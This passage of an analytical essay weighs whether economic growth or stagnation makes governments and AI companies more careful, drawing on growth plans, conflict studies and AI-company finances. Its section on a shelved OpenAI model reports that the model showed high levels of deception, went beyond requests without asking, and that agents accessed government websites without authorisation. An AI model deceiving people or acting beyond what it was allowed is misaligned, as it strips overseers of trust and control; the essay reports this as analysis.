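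A falling share would matter less if safety research needed little compute. Once researchers find a better way to train a model, developers can apply it to every copy at almost no extra cost. But a company that runs ten times as many AI agents has about ten times as much behaviour to supervise.

### When a weak economy makes AI more attractive

Slow growth could make governments less careful with AI, because they might see it as the remedy. If AI adds one percentage point to growth, it doubles the growth rate of an economy that was growing at 1%, but raises the growth rate of one that was growing at 4% by only a quarter. Voters whose incomes have stagnated may also have less patience with people who call for delay.

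Official plans give some support to this idea. The British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 presents AI as a way to raise economic growth and recommends that regulators report every year on how they have enabled AI-driven growth. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, written for the European Commission, blamed Europe's slow growth largely on weak productivity and listed heavy regulation of technology among the obstacles.

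Negele and colleagues similarly argue that Europe should treat AGI as more than a regulatory matter, and that enough compute, data, talent and investment could "help unlock new growth". They also want Europe to influence global rules for safe AI. The British plan also recommends expanding the country's AI Safety Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities. So a government can want both growth and safety from AI, although these plans do not specify which it would choose if the two conflicted.

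Stagnation also makes it harder for countries that want AI to pursue it. Negele and colleagues note that economic stagnation and political divisions complicate long-term investment and reform in Europe. A government with little money may announce an ambitious AI strategy and then fail to pay for the data centres it needs.

Comparing Europe with the United States gives little support to the idea that slow growth makes countries careless with AI. The US economy has grown faster than the European Union's, yet the EU adopted the stricter AI law, while the US government called its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race" and promised to remove regulations. Differences in law and politics probably explain more of this contrast than growth rates do, and the United States also has more AI companies that would bear the cost of strict rules.

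People could react in opposite ways to either slow growth or a boom. A long period of slow growth might make them desperate for new technology, or convince them that technology rarely delivers what its supporters promise. A boom might make them feel secure enough to wait, or so confident that they ignore warnings.

### Whether prosperity reduces conflict and rivalry

Growth could also make people more careful by reducing the risk of war, as Christiano expected. The evidence that growth reduces this risk is strongest in poor countries. In *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2004), Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti studied 41 African countries between 1981 and 1999. They used changes in rainfall, which wars do not cause, to separate the effect of growth on war from the effect of war on growth. When growth fell by five percentage points, the likelihood of civil conflict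 in the following year rose by about half. The economist Antonio Ciccone has disputed how they used the rainfall data.

Even if the finding is right, it has little bearing on the countries that build advanced AI, where civil war is unlikely. Rivalry between powerful states is the more relevant danger, and such states can compete fiercely while getting richer. The American nuclear stockpile grew from a few hundred weapons in 1950 to more than 31,000 in 1967, during one of the fastest periods of economic growth in history. A poorer United States and Soviet Union would have found it harder to pay for such an arms race.

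Uneven growth can also create rivals. China could not compete with the United States in AI if it were still as poor as it was in 1980. If a country with half the output of the leading power grows at 4% a year while the leader grows at 1%, it catches up in about 24 years. The leader may then accept more risk to stay ahead. If both countries grow at the same rate, however fast, their relative positions do not change.

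Prosperity might still reduce rivalry by encouraging trade, because countries that depend on each other lose more from a war. But in AI, governments now fight over trade too. Negele and colleagues point out that China has used other countries' economic dependence on it as a weapon, and they describe American limits on chip exports as a sign that AI has become a central area of strategic competition.

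### OpenAI's shelved model

AI companies with plenty of money should find it easier to hold back a dangerous product. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two related models only a few weeks later. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company then cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which people expected to be much better at working without human help.

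The improvement seems to have been closely connected to the danger. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that Jain described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the original request without asking for further directions.

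OpenAI could afford the decision. It has $130 billion on its balance sheet and expects to use up $45 billion this year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). At that rate, its money would last almost three years. By the end of November, its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, roughly 20% below its own expectations, or about $1 billion a month. Even if the cancelled release had caused the whole shortfall, which is unlikely, two months of it would have cost OpenAI less than 2% of the money it holds.

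The delay was also short. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Holding back a model for a month or two is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a profitable ability for good.

Money is only one possible reason for the decision. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the cancellation, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown. Customers might also have refused to give important work to a model that deceived people. A poorer company under the same pressure might have made the same decision. Soon after raising $81 billion by selling shares, Anthropic decided to delay training its next model, but we can't tell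 from two rich companies how poor ones would behave.

A better theoretical reason to expect caution from valuable companies is that they have more to lose. If an accident causes $100 billion of damage, a company worth $1 trillion might have to pay for all of it. A company worth $5 billion would go bankrupt, and other people would bear the remaining $95 billion. If the smaller company is about to run out of money anyway, its owners lose almost nothing by taking the risk. This reasoning applies only to harm that a company could pay for afterwards, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed most people.

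Investors can also make a rich company less patient. Much of OpenAI's value depends on future growth, so it needs to keep growing even while it has plenty of cash. According to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI lost $13.5 billion on its operations in the last quarter. It is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target, and it plans to go public in 2027.

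OpenAI also faces pressure from competitors. Forlini reports that Google's newest model is gaining market share and that Anthropic has won many business customers. Some early testers disliked GPT-6.2, and one preferred an Anthropic model for programming. If OpenAI shelves its next model, some of its customers can switch to a competitor's model within days.

OpenAI's revenue had just grown by 50% in a quarter when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Its revenue has hardly grown since. If OpenAI finds similar faults in another model before it sells shares in 2027, its decision will be better evidence of whether an AI company stays careful when caution might cost it the money it needs.
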